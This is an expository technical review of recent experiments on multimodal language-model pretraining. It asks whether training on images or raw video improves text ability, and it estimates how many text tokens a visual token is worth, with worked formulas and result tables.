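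Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, tested whether predicting pixels improves a language model enough to justify the extra training time. They trained models on images of pages from scientific documents, and in one version they added a decoder with about 300 million parameters to reconstruct each page. This made training take about 1.4 times as long. The model scored 75.4% with the decoder and 76.0% without it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 81.9% with the decoder and 81.7% without it. The decoder therefore brought no consistent benefit. Document pages contain little random texture, though, so the result may not apply to ordinary video.

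### Predicting the next visual feature

The version without a decoder predicts the encoder's description of the next patch, called its features, instead of the patch's pixels. These features leave out much of the fine detail. Tong and colleagues measured this loss in SigLIP 2. The quality of images reconstructed from the features fell from 29.6 decibels at the first layer to 20.9 at the last, which means that the squared error grew more than sevenfold. Over the same layers, simple classifiers trained on each layer's output became better at naming the main object in a photograph, with accuracy rising from 12.8% to 86.3%.

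Hwang and colleagues applied feature prediction to raw video. They started with Qwen3-1.7B, a finished language model from Alibaba, and gave it mid-training, which is further training on bulk data before a model learns to follow instructions. The model reads the patches of each frame row by row and predicts the feature of the next one. The loss is the average over all patches of the cosine distance:

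L = 1 − cos(v̂, v)

where v̂ is the predicted feature and v the actual one. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The encoder keeps learning in this setup, which creates a loophole, because making all features alike would make them trivial to predict. To discourage this, the training procedure treats v as a fixed target and does not adjust the encoder to bring v closer to the prediction.

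Cosine distance has a weakness when a scene could continue in several ways. If a door is equally likely to open or stay shut, the best single prediction is a blend of the two features, which may describe neither outcome. Zhang and colleagues use a contrastive loss instead, which works like a multiple-choice question. The model's prediction û has to pick out the correct feature u from all the features in the batch (the group of examples that the model processes together):

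L = −ln [ exp(cos(û, u)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(û, uⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum in the denominator covers every candidate uⱼ, including the correct one. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the probabilities. At the team's value of 0.07, a candidate whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times its probability. A vague prediction that resembles many patches equally therefore has a high loss, even if it is fairly close to the correct one. The team combines this loss with the usual text loss and keeps the encoder frozen. It has tested the method only on documents and leaves open whether it would work for photographs or video.

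In both versions, the loss falls when the model predicts what the next patch shows, and neither needs captions. To test whether captions would work better, Hwang and colleagues trained otherwise identical models to predict a written caption of the current frame or of the next one, then gave all the models the same instruction training on images.

| What the model predicted in mid-training | Video tests | Image tests |
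|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 49.7 | 48.7 |
| Caption of the current frame | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Caption of the next frame | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| Next visual feature | 52.6 | 53.8 |

Predicting features did as well as predicting the next caption, and it didn't require running a 30-billion-parameter model to write the captions. It is less clear that the model learned from motion, because each frame consists of about 576 tokens, so nearly every prediction is of another patch of the same frame. The team has not yet tried shuffling the frames, which would show whether their order matters.

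This training is also not entirely caption-free. The encoder, an earlier version of SigLIP, learned from captioned images, so its features already reflect what people tend to write about pictures. Still, a developer has to train an encoder only once and can then use it on any amount of video.

### Which encoder works best

Tong and colleagues compared SigLIP 2 with other encoders by training a model with each. Two of these, DINOv2 and WebSSL, learn from images alone. They also tested the autoencoders of the image generators Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, whose features preserve what a decoder needs to rebuild the picture. Finally, they trained a model without an encoder, using the raw pixel values of each patch. The model received 256 tokens per image in every case.

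All of these models had a text perplexity close to that of a model trained only on text, and some did slightly better. The raw-pixel model had the best perplexity, so predicting pixels does not seem to harm language, even if it uses some of the model's capacity. The visual results differed far more. SigLIP 2 beat both autoencoders at answering questions about images and at generating them, although developers had long assumed that generation required an autoencoder. The raw-pixel model produced worse pictures than SigLIP 2 but came fairly close on questions, even though SigLIP 2 had already been trained and the raw-pixel model had to learn everything from scratch.

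The team also tested a method that continually rebalances the text and image losses so that neither dominates. The table shows its effect with three of the encoders. The image score measures how well generated pictures match detailed descriptions, and higher is better.

| Encoder | Text perplexity | Image score | Text perplexity, rebalanced | Image score, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 15.06 | 0.570 | 15.36 | 0.612 |
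| FLUX.1 | 14.96 | 0.498 | 15.14 | 0.510 |
| Stable Diffusion | 15.13 | 0.470 | 15.35 | 0.480 |

With fixed loss weights, text perplexity varied by only 0.17 across encoders. Rebalancing the losses raised perplexity by 0.18 to 0.30, so the weight of the image loss affected text more than the choice of encoder did.

Li and colleagues found a similarly small effect with discrete tokens. They compared two versions of a tokenizer called UniTok, one of which had also learned to capture the meaning of images. The text loss was 2.873 with that version and 2.883 with the other, a difference of about 1% in perplexity. Tong and colleagues call a gap of about this size marginal, but Li and colleagues treat theirs as real and look for its cause. When they trained the models to predict only text, with images as context, the gap largely disappeared. It had come from predicting the image tokens, which competed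 with text inside the same model.

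## Does training on images or video make a model better at text?

In controlled experiments so far, training on images or video has made almost no difference to how well a model predicts ordinary text. One group found that training on pictures helped its largest model answer written questions about space, such as which object someone would reach after a series of moves, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

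These effects are hard to measure because visual data usually comes with text, such as captions, and training on it takes extra compute. If a model then does better or worse on language, the cause could be the images, the captions or the longer training.

### Adding video to a fixed amount of text

Raw video avoids the problem of captions. Tong and colleagues compared four models, each with about 1.5 billion parameters active per token. They trained one on 520 billion tokens of web text, and the other three on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. The multimodal tokens came from raw video for one model, captioned web images for another, and a mixture of both, plus clips labeled with actions, for the third.

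The team measured perplexity on held-out text from the web collection used for training and from Notes, an in-house corpus that is less like the training data. On the web text, the model trained with raw video matched the text-only model or did slightly better. The full mixture was only slightly worse than text alone, and captioned images gave the worst perplexity. On Notes, the three mixtures ranked in the same order, but all did worse than the text-only model. Visual data may therefore make a model slightly worse at unfamiliar kinds of writing, although the team expects this gap to narrow with more training.

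This result shows that text and video are compatible, but not that video can replace text. All four models trained on 520 billion text tokens, so the video was added without reducing the amount of text. A test of replacement would cut the text, say to 260 billion tokens, and check whether adding video made up for the loss.

More text would probably have helped. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for their scaling law, another 520 billion tokens of text would have lowered perplexity by just under 4%. The video doubled the number of tokens, so it took about as much compute as that extra text would have, but Tong and colleagues describe the video's effect on text as minimal.

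They also ran a smaller experiment that varied the amount of text. It covered every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion text tokens with the same five amounts of image tokens, except zero of both. Adding images to a fixed amount of text changed perplexity very little, improving it slightly on web text and worsening it slightly on Notes. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, going from 50 billion to 100 billion text tokens should lower perplexity by about 7%. If 50 billion image tokens could replace the added text, the improvement would have been easy to see. Adding text, however, consistently improved the models' ability to generate images.

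Another comparison gave mixed results. At a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, a model trained on text and images did slightly better on web text than a text-only model, with a perplexity of 13.3 compared with 13.6. Among mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, the text-only model did better, with 12.0 compared with 12.3. These differences are only 2% to 3%. It is unclear from the paper whether the budget includes the compute spent on visual tokens. If it does, the multimodal models reached these scores with less text, which would make their results more impressive.

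The models' design may also have protected their text ability. In the 520-billion-token comparison, text and visual tokens shared the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, but had separate feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. In another test, this separation lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13, or about 5%. A model that shared all its layers might have lost more from the visual data, but it might also have benefited more, because a model with separate layers can't use much of what its visual feed-forward layers learn when it processes text.

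### Why captions did more harm than video

Tong and colleagues suspect that captions made text perplexity worse because they differ from ordinary writing. To measure the difference, they took 100,000 samples from each dataset, used a language model to turn each sample into a vector representing its content, and averaged the vectors for each dataset. The cosine distance from the average for web text was 0.196 for captions from the web, 0.215 for captions from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and 0.286 for new captions that a model wrote for web images. Text perplexity was worse with the more distant captions, especially on Notes.

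The machine-written captions were unusual because the team told the captioning model to write one or two sentences packed with information and not to begin with "A", "An" or "The". A language model trained on many such sentences could learn to predict the same style in other text, which would make it worse at predicting normal prose.

This explanation fits the good result for raw video, which adds no text and therefore no unusual text. But a correlation across three datasets is weak evidence, and the datasets differ in their images as well as their captions. A better test would train on the captions without the images.

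### Replacing the images with blanks

In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent compared pairs of models at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. They trained both models in each pair from scratch on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. One model received the images. The other received the same blank vector in place of every image patch, with the captions, their order and the gaps between them unchanged.

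Because everything else was identical, any difference within a pair should come from the content of the images or from chance. The group measured the gap in text loss as

gap = (loss with blanks − loss with images) / loss with images

A positive gap means the images helped. On ordinary text, the gap averaged −0.006% and ranged from −0.095% to +0.128% across model sizes and compute budgets. Even the largest gap is tiny, since at a loss of 2.5, a gap of 0.1% changes perplexity by about 0.25%. Images also had almost no effect on the best split of compute between model size and amount of training data.

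The models did learn from the pictures. On text that accompanied images, the models given blanks in place of pictures had a higher loss at every compute budget, and the gap grew from about 3.4% to 8.1% as the compute used for multimodal data increased 24-fold. A photograph makes its caption easier to predict, and larger training runs made better use of the pictures. This growing advantage didn't carry over to ordinary text.

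The group also gave the models 15 general language tests, covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and common sense, and 15 spatial tests that contained no images. The table shows the average scores in percent.

| Active parameters | Language, images | Language, blanks | Spatial, images | Spatial, blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 21.95 | 21.96 | 15.41 | 15.10 |
| 128 million | 24.34 | 24.25 | 24.28 | 20.66 |
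| 340 million | 30.03 | 29.25 | 25.01 | 25.03 |
| 590 million | 34.00 | 34.36 | 28.13 | 26.97 |
| 874 million | 36.96 | 36.64 | 30.27 | 29.05 |
| 3 billion | 46.33 | 45.75 | 44.25 | 39.87 |

The language scores stayed within 0.8 points of each other at every size. Scores on individual tests differed much more, in both directions. At 3 billion parameters, the model with images scored 4.3 points higher on a test of social common sense and 4.2 points lower on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Differences this large on single tests probably reflect chance as much as any effect of the images, because the group trained each model only once.

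The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the captions, because both models in each pair trained on them. An earlier study by the same group, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), included that effect by comparing models trained on 250 billion tokens of text alone with models trained on the same text plus 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens. For the largest models, the average score over 16 text tests was 44.8 with text alone and 46.0 with the most multimodal data.

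The two papers give the same scores for the 3-billion-parameter model with images, so they appear to share that training run, which allows a three-way comparison. On the 15 general language tests common to both papers, the average is 45.4 for text alone, 45.8 with captions and blanks, and 46.3 with captions and pictures. This is the order one would expect if captions and pictures each helped a little, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

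The earlier study's loss figures are more informative. Adding multimodal tokens equal to 30% of the text increased total compute by 30%, but Wu and colleagues estimated that a model trained on this mixture needed only 16.9% more compute than the text-only model to reach the same loss. That means it needed about 10% less compute on ordinary text. This benefit probably came from the writing in the captions and illustrated documents rather than from the pictures, because the later experiment found the same loss on ordinary text when blanks replaced the pictures.

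This also suggests that text accompanying images isn't always harmful. Tong and colleagues used short captions and excluded documents that mix pictures with longer passages of text, but Wu and colleagues included them. If an illustrated web page contains ordinary prose, a model can learn from it as it would from any other page.

Both papers use images only as context and calculate the loss on text tokens alone, so the near-zero gap applies only to this way of learning from images. Learning to predict how a scene looks or changes might help a model more with text, or it might interfere with language, as Li and colleagues found with discrete image tokens. Tong and colleagues' models predicted video frames, and their text perplexity also hardly changed.

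### Spatial reasoning from text alone

The main evidence for some transfer from images to language comes from the spatial tests. At the largest size, the model trained with images scored 44.25%, while the model trained with blanks scored 39.87%. Both models had trained on the same words and were tested only on written questions.

The tests fall into six groups, which count equally towards the average. The table shows the final scores of the two largest models. The last column gives the average gap over 13 evaluations during their training.

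| Type of test | Images | Blanks | Final gap | Average gap during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positions | 44.0 | 41.2 | 2.8 | within 0.6 of zero |
| Locating objects | 40.0 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Navigation | 44.6 | 42.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Geometry | 48.1 | 44.0 | 4.1 | within 0.6 of zero |
| Everyday physics | 61.2 | 57.5 | 3.7 | within 0.6 of zero |
| Planning moves | 27.6 | 21.0 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

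The model with images finished ahead in every group, but only three groups showed a lasting advantage. Wu and colleagues point out that these three require a model to keep track of an arrangement of objects or update it step by step. The other groups can more often be solved with verbal rules or general knowledge. For example, someone who has never seen a wet floor can learn from reading that it is slippery. This explanation is plausible, but Wu and colleagues came up with it after seeing the results, and the groups overlap.

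Some group scores also depend heavily on a single test. Most of the advantage in locating objects comes from 245 questions about colored objects, on which the models scored 54.9% and 39.6%. In geometry, the model with images did better at recognizing shapes from written coordinates but slightly worse on a set of textbook-style problems.

The planning test shows most clearly what changed. The model reads a description of some blocks on a table and must write out every move needed to build a tower in a given order. One illegal move or a missing block makes the whole answer wrong. The group collected four answers to each of 491 problems. On towers of 5 to 12 blocks, the model with images succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the model with blanks.

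In a ten-block example, the model with images wrote a correct plan of 18 actions on all four attempts, while the model with blanks failed every time. In one answer, the model with blanks stacked three blocks in the wrong order, then stopped. Across all the problems, it produced 1,121 plans that were legal but missed the goal, compared with 523 for the model with images. The model with images gave more answers with illegal moves, such as trying to pick up a block with another on top of it (882, compared with 427). Images may have helped it work out the whole arrangement, but they didn't stop it from breaking the rules at individual steps.

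The size of the overall gain is unclear, because scores changed too much between evaluations to measure it to within a few points. The model with images finished 4.4 points ahead, one of the largest gaps in the run. Its average lead over all 13 evaluations was 1.9 points, and in three of them the model with blanks was slightly ahead. Both models also improved sharply over the last 25 billion tokens, by 5.6 points with images and 3.7 with blanks. On the planning test, the model with blanks rose from 5.9% to 21.0% in that stretch.

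The gap doesn't grow steadily with model size either. It was 3.6 points at 128 million parameters, close to zero at 340 million and about 1.2 points at the next two sizes. The earlier study found a similar advantage on one written spatial test, where the largest multimodal model scored 41.4% and the text-only model scored 36.0%. But the text-only model had scored 40.3% one evaluation earlier. The two studies also use the same training run with images, so neither independently confirms the other.

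Still, a modest real effect seems more likely than none. The model with images was ahead in ten of the 13 evaluations and at five of the six sizes. Pictures should also help most with written questions like these, because they show spatial arrangements directly. Training the largest pair again a few times would settle whether the effect is real, but each repeat would mean training two more models on 325 billion tokens.

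### Further training of a finished model on raw video

Developers who already have a good language model may not want to start from scratch, so Hwang and colleagues tested further training of an existing model, Qwen3-1.7B, on raw video. Using the feature-prediction method described in the previous section, they trained it on 64.4 billion visual tokens and no text. The tokens came from 7 million YouTube clips covering 80 seconds each, or about 155,000 hours of footage. The team then trained both this model and an unmodified copy of Qwen3-1.7B to follow instructions about images, using the same 3.9 million examples, and gave both 14 text tests.

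The model trained on video averaged 48.9, and the one trained without it averaged 48.0. The original Qwen3-1.7B, before any training on video or image instructions, averaged 51.4. Video thus appeared to reduce the damage from the image instructions by about a quarter, but it did not make the model better at text than the original.

Most of the damage was in mathematics and multi-step reasoning, as these scores show.

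| Test | Original model | Image instructions only | Video, then image instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.4 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 45.6 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| BBH (multi-step reasoning) | 38.9 | 23.9 | 29.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 51.4 | 48.0 | 48.9 |

Such losses are common when developers add vision to a language model. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of models for Basque, found the same problem and reduced it by adding written instructions to the training data, though the models still did considerably worse on text than before. Hwang and colleagues used only examples with images in their instruction training, so adding written instructions would probably recover some of the lost ability without any video. They suggest that video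 may help because it gets the model used to visual tokens, so the later instruction training would have less to change.

Three tests, GSM8K, MATH500 and BBH, account for 0.82 points of the 0.86-point difference in the averages, so almost all of the apparent benefit of video comes from them. The gains and losses on the other 11 tests roughly cancel out. Those three tests are also the least stable. When the team repeated the instruction training from the same starting point, the BBH score differed by 11.7 points between runs. A difference that large on one test shifts a 14-test average by 0.84 points, almost exactly the advantage attributed to video. The experiment is therefore good evidence that raw video didn't seriously harm the model's text ability, but little evidence that it helped.

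The team's comparison with captions is consistent with Tong and colleagues' explanation. Models trained to predict a caption instead of the next visual feature averaged 47.4 on text, about 0.6 points below the model with no mid-training. This difference is also small compared with the variation between runs.

Video had a clearer effect on visual tests, but nearly all of the improvement came in the first 30% of training, which covered 19.5 billion visual tokens, or about 47,000 hours of footage. Scores changed by less than half a point over the remaining 108,000 hours, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use video as a large new supply of training data. A larger model, or one that processed more than one frame every five seconds, might keep improving for longer.

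The team has not tested shuffled frames, so the gains could also come from practice with visual tokens rather than from learning how events unfold. In that case, still photographs might serve the same purpose.

### When text is actually scarce

None of these three experiments replaced text with visual data. Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) did replace some text in *Loop Before You Leap*, though at a very small scale. They trained models with 97 million parameters on 100 million words, roughly the amount in a thousand novels, for about ten passes. In the multimodal version, captions paired with images replaced half the words.

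The main test was BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A standard model scored 75.2% when trained on ordinary text and 71.4% when half of the text was captions paired with images. A model that passes each input through the same layers four times scored 76.2% with ordinary text, 70.5% with captions but no images, and 72.3% with captions and images.

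Images may thus have recovered about a third of what the model lost, but the estimate of 1.85 points has a 95% confidence interval from −1.67 to 5.37, so the true effect could be zero. The change in text clearly mattered more. Besides adding captions, the team kept only half of the original text, and that half contained twice the original share of conversations with children and no subtitles or encyclopedia articles. The timing of the captions also mattered. Models that trained mostly on captions towards the end scored 66.6%, compared with 72.7% for those that ended mostly on ordinary text.

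The experiment was a hard test for images because each picture reached the model as a single vector, which holds little information about where things are, and because one would not expect photographs to teach grammar. On a test of world knowledge, the standard model scored almost the same with half the ordinary text removed. The comparison involved only 50 million words, so it is weak evidence that images can replace text about the world, but it suggests that the answer may depend on which ability a developer measures.

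The text scarcity in Hotta and colleagues' experiment is closer to what developers expect to face. They had little more than one distinct text token per parameter and had to repeat their data. Tong and colleagues had about 350 text tokens per parameter, and Wu and colleagues had at least 80 at every model size. Both ratios are well above the 20 or so that makes the best use of compute, so these small models had ample text. A developer who has run out of text would have a very large model and too little new text to train it. Visual data could be more useful in that case because the model would have spare capacity and fewer other sources to learn from.

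In the larger experiments so far, images had no visible effect on the loss for ordinary text in models from 71 million to 3 billion parameters, a 42-fold range. But Llama 3.1-405B has 135 times as many active parameters as the largest of these models and trained on about 60 times as much text. Predicting its behavior from models this small would be risky, particularly for abilities the smaller models failed completely at, such as planning long towers of blocks. A direct test would be to train a large model on a limited body of text until further repetition stopped helping, then add video and check whether the text loss started to fall again.

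## How much text is one visual token worth?

A visual token seems to be worth almost nothing for predicting ordinary text. Two sets of experiments imply a value near zero, and a third implies a negative value, with each visual token cancelling the benefit of about half a text token. But a visual token may be worth more than a text token for answering written questions that require spatial reasoning.

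### Calculating the value

Suppose a developer trains a model of a given size on T text tokens and V visual tokens, and call the resulting text loss L(T, V). The text-equivalent value k is the number that satisfies

L(T, V) = L(T + kV, 0)

The visual tokens lower the text loss as much as kV extra text tokens would, or raise it if k is negative.

Finding k requires a formula for how text loss falls as the amount of text grows. For a fixed model size, the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues reduces to

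L = E + B/Dᵝ

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. If adding visual tokens cuts the data term, B/Dᵝ, by a fraction f, then

B/(T + kV)ᵝ = (1 − f) · B/Tᵝ

B cancels out, and rearranging gives

k = (T/V) · [(1 − f)^(−1/β) − 1]

As an invented example, suppose that adding 520 billion video tokens to 520 billion text tokens cuts the data term by 1%. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at 0.28, and 0.99 to the power of −1/0.28 is about 1.037, so the video helped as much as 3.7% more text, or about 19 billion tokens. Dividing 19 billion by the 520 billion video tokens gives a k of about 0.04.

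An effect this small would be very hard to detect. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the data term at 520 billion tokens is about 0.22, so cutting it by 1% lowers perplexity by 0.2%. Chance alone can cause differences of that size. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) repeated some of their training runs with three random seeds, and the loss varied by up to 0.3%. In the example, a 0.3% error in the loss would shift k by more than 0.1.

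Visual data would have a more noticeable effect if the model had less text. The table shows how far perplexity would fall for different values of k, using the same constants.

| k | 25 billion text, 100 billion visual | 100 billion of each | 520 billion of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

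### Estimates from published experiments

Tong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues do not report k, so the values below are new calculations from their published results. Values that rely on Hoffmann and colleagues' constants are only rough, because those constants describe different models and data.

Tong and colleagues' grid of small models includes the combination in the table's first column, 25 billion text tokens with 100 billion multimodal tokens from captioned stock photographs. The paper describes the effect on text perplexity as minimal and plots it, but doesn't list the numbers. If perplexity changed by less than 1%, k is between −0.02 and 0.02. If it changed by up to 2%, k could be anywhere between −0.04 and 0.04. A k of 0.1 would have lowered perplexity by over 4%, which would be hard to call minimal.

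That estimate covers images and captions together. The comparison in which Wu and colleagues replaced images with blanks isolates the effect of the images. The largest gap in favor of images was 0.128% of the text loss, or 0.0032 at a loss of 2.5. That is about 1.2% of the data term for the 250 billion text tokens each model trained on, and adding 11 billion text tokens would reduce the loss by the same amount. Dividing those 11 billion tokens by the 75 billion multimodal tokens gives a k of 0.15. The largest gap in favor of blanks gives a k of −0.10, and the average gap gives −0.007.

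The average is the better guide because the extremes are probably due to chance. But all three values are too close to zero, because the 75 billion tokens include captions and other text. If only half of them were image patches, each value would double, and the average would still be only about −0.01.

Estimates of the world's stock of video assume a higher k. Epoch AI counts each second of video as 22 text tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues count it as 30. At one frame per second and 256 visual tokens per frame, those rates correspond to k values of 0.09 and 0.12. The comparison with blanks doesn't rule out values that high, but its average is well below them.

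The earlier study by Wu and colleagues suggests a much higher number, though probably not because of the images. They fitted curves of text loss against compute for models trained with 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token. All the curves had the same shape, so a single factor, Γ, gives the text compute a mixture needs to match a text-only model, as a fraction of that model's compute. With 0.1 multimodal tokens per text token, Γ is 0.952, so the mixture reached the same loss with 4.8% less text compute.

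If each multimodal token is worth k text tokens and there are r of them per text token, then Γ(1 + rk) = 1, and so

k = (1/Γ − 1)/r

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Γ | k, all multimodal tokens | k, latest addition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

If the text in the captions and illustrated documents is as useful as any other text and the pictures are worth nothing, a k of 0.37 would mean that 37% of the tokens were text. That would fit the near-zero result for pictures alone. The last column suggests that each further addition helps less, but an error of just 0.01 in the last Γ would change the 0.19 by about 0.12.

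### The value depends on the goal

The same method works for test scores. On written questions about space, the largest model that Wu and colleagues trained with blanks improved by about 4.2 percentage points each time its training data doubled, according to a line fitted through its 13 evaluations. The model trained with images scored 1.9 points higher on average. The model with blanks would have needed about 37% more data to close that gap. That is 92 billion tokens on top of its 250 billion text tokens, or 1.2 text tokens for each of the 75 billion multimodal tokens. Using the final lead of 4.4 points instead raises k to about 3.5.

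Neither figure is reliable, because the scores fluctuated so much. The calculation also compares images with ordinary web text, most of which has little to do with spatial reasoning. A developer who wanted a model to plan towers of blocks could generate written practice problems, which might well be worth more per token than either images or web text.

k isn't useful for tasks that involve looking at an image, because a model that has never processed an image can't read a chart, however much text it trains on. But text can replace some of the visual data. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of these questions plus 80 billion tokens of text, raw video or captioned images. All of the mixed models, including the one given text, answered questions about images better than the model trained only on those questions.

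Text that accompanies a picture is another special case. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of images over blanks on such text doubled with each roughly 15-fold increase in compute. A single value of k for "language" would not reflect this growth.

### What a low value costs

A visual token takes as much compute to train on as a text token. If a visual token is worth k text tokens, matching one text token takes 1/k visual tokens and so 1/k times the compute. At the invented value of k = 0.04, that is 25 times the compute. Matching another 520 billion text tokens would then take 13 trillion video tokens.

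If k were 0.04 and stayed the same however much video the developer added, YouTube's roughly 2,200 trillion visual tokens would be worth 88 trillion text tokens. That is a useful amount, a little under a third of the estimated stock of usable text. But training a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B on all that video would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, whereas training it on 88 trillion tokens of real text would take about 2 × 10²⁶. If k were 0.01, YouTube would be worth only 22 trillion text tokens, and training on it would take just as much compute.

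Models can train on the same text several times with little harm, so each token in a second pass over good text is worth far more than 0.04 new text tokens. A developer interested only in text loss should repeat the text several times before adding video.

The value per token also depends on the encoder. If a better encoder represented each frame in 64 tokens instead of 256 and kept everything useful, k would be four times as high and the video would take a quarter as much compute to process, but the value per hour of footage would stay the same. Sampling extra frames that are nearly identical lowers k and increases the compute needed. A k measured with one encoder and frame rate therefore doesn't apply to another.

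### Scaling laws for mixed data

A constant k also leaves out the possibility that visual data becomes more or less useful as models grow. Researchers have tried to capture this with scaling laws for mixed data, including an influential one that Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026), that law starts with a separate scaling law for each kind of data, then adds a constant for synergy (the benefit of training on two kinds together) and competition terms that depend on model size and the amount of data.

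Because the synergy is constant and the competition weakens with scale, the benefit exceeds the harm beyond a certain scale. Aghajanyan and colleagues call this threshold the competition barrier. If the same held for text loss, k would be negative for small models and positive for large ones, and experiments on small models would underestimate the value of visual data. There is little sign of this so far. The gap Wu and colleagues measured on ordinary text stayed near zero at every model size.

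In 2025, Mustafa Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on images and text. According to Ma and Narayanan, Shukor's team found little difference between architectures at large scale, but smaller models did better when they processed images and text together from the first layer. The team's scaling law predicts one combined loss, so it can't show whether images improved the text predictions. The July 2026 study by Wu and colleagues fits separate curves for ordinary text and for text that accompanies images, so k can be calculated from it.

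Khandelwal and colleagues estimated the effect on text directly. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters on text, images and audio, in 268 experiments. For text and images alone, and without repeated data, their formula for the effective amount of text is

effective text = T · exp(v · V/(T + V))

The fitted value of v is −0.558. With a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the fraction V/(T + V) is 0.091, so the text loses about 5% of its value. The paper puts the loss at 50.7 billion text tokens, which makes k about −0.5.

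The group considered the simpler formula T + kV but rejected it because it fails when k is negative. If k is −0.5, a mixture with more than two image tokens per text token would count as a negative amount of text. The exponential version always stays above zero.

Their law has a second penalty, because the two kinds of data share the model's parameters. In the same example, this penalty reduces the model's effective size for text by about 4%. If text made up only a tenth of the training data, the reduction would be 34%.

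This k is surprisingly far below the others. One likely reason is that these models had to predict discrete image tokens from a vocabulary of about 131,000. Li and colleagues also found that predicting discrete image tokens competed with text. Another is that the models' design made text and images compete for the same experts. Tong and colleagues' model had 256 small experts and used 16 per token, and most experts came to specialize in text. Khandelwal and colleagues' models used two of 16 larger experts for each token, plus one that was always active, and the group found no such specialization.

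The coefficient doesn't seem to apply to other designs. For Tong and colleagues' mixture of 520 billion text tokens and 520 billion raw video tokens, it implies that the text would lose about 24% of its value. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, that loss would raise perplexity by nearly 2%, even without the second penalty. But the video didn't worsen performance on web text.

The value of −0.5 is also less certain than the law's overall accuracy suggests. In three test runs not used for fitting, eight of nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the actual losses. But losing 5% of a trillion text tokens changes the text loss by only about 0.1%, so accurate predictions of the total loss are weak evidence about this effect. The effect was larger in some of the mixtures used for fitting, perhaps half a percent where images made up a quarter of the tokens, so it is probably real for these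 models. It is harder to tell how much of the harm comes from each penalty, since both grow with the share of images.

The one poor prediction was for text. The group took a finished text-only model and trained it further on 10 billion text tokens, 20 billion image tokens and 20 billion audio tokens. Its text loss rose sharply and did not settle. The prediction was accurate when text made up 80% of the further training.

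Repeating visual data also stops helping quickly. In the fitted law, a second pass over the same images is worth 63% as much as new images, a third 23% and a fifth 3%, so endless repetition could at most double their value. If this result holds more widely, Epoch AI's high-end estimate for 2030, which assumes ten passes, overstates the visual part about fivefold. However, the result concerns how well models predict visual data, and mixture-of-experts models may tolerate less repetition than other models.

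The group also used the law to plan a model with 120 billion total parameters and a budget of 15 trillion tokens. It assumed that 15 trillion tokens of text, 1 trillion of images and 500 billion of audio were available, and it weighted all three losses equally. The best plan used only 9.7 trillion text tokens, with 2.6 passes over the images and 5.3 over the audio. Visual tokens were worth including because reducing visual loss was itself a goal, even though they made the model worse at text according to the same law.

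### How the need for visual data grows with model size

Tong and colleagues found that a model needs much more visual data, relative to text, as it gets larger. They trained models of several sizes at each compute budget and found which size gave the lowest loss for text and which gave the lowest loss for images. As the compute budget C grows, the best number of parameters N and the best number of tokens D follow

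N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ Cᵇ, where a + b = 1

For text, a was 0.47 and b was 0.53, so model size and training data should grow almost equally. For images, a was 0.37 and b was 0.63. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore calls for about 11 times as many text tokens but 18 times as many image tokens.

The difference is much larger at equal model size, which is the relevant comparison for a single model because it has only one parameter count. Solving the first relation for C and substituting it into the second gives D ∝ N^(b/a). The exponent b/a is 1.13 for text and 1.70 for images. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters therefore raises the ideal amount of text about 180-fold and the ideal amount of visual data about 2,500-fold. The ratio of visual data to text rises 14-fold over that range, and 51-fold from 1 billion to a trillion parameters. These figures describe changes in the ratio,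 so a model with 100 billion parameters doesn't necessarily need 14 visual tokens for every text token.

A developer of a large model would have to either give it too little visual data or train it on more text than is efficient for its size. A large model could make use of a large collection of video, but the extra data improves the model's predictions of images, and the experiment gives no reason to think that it would reduce the need for text.

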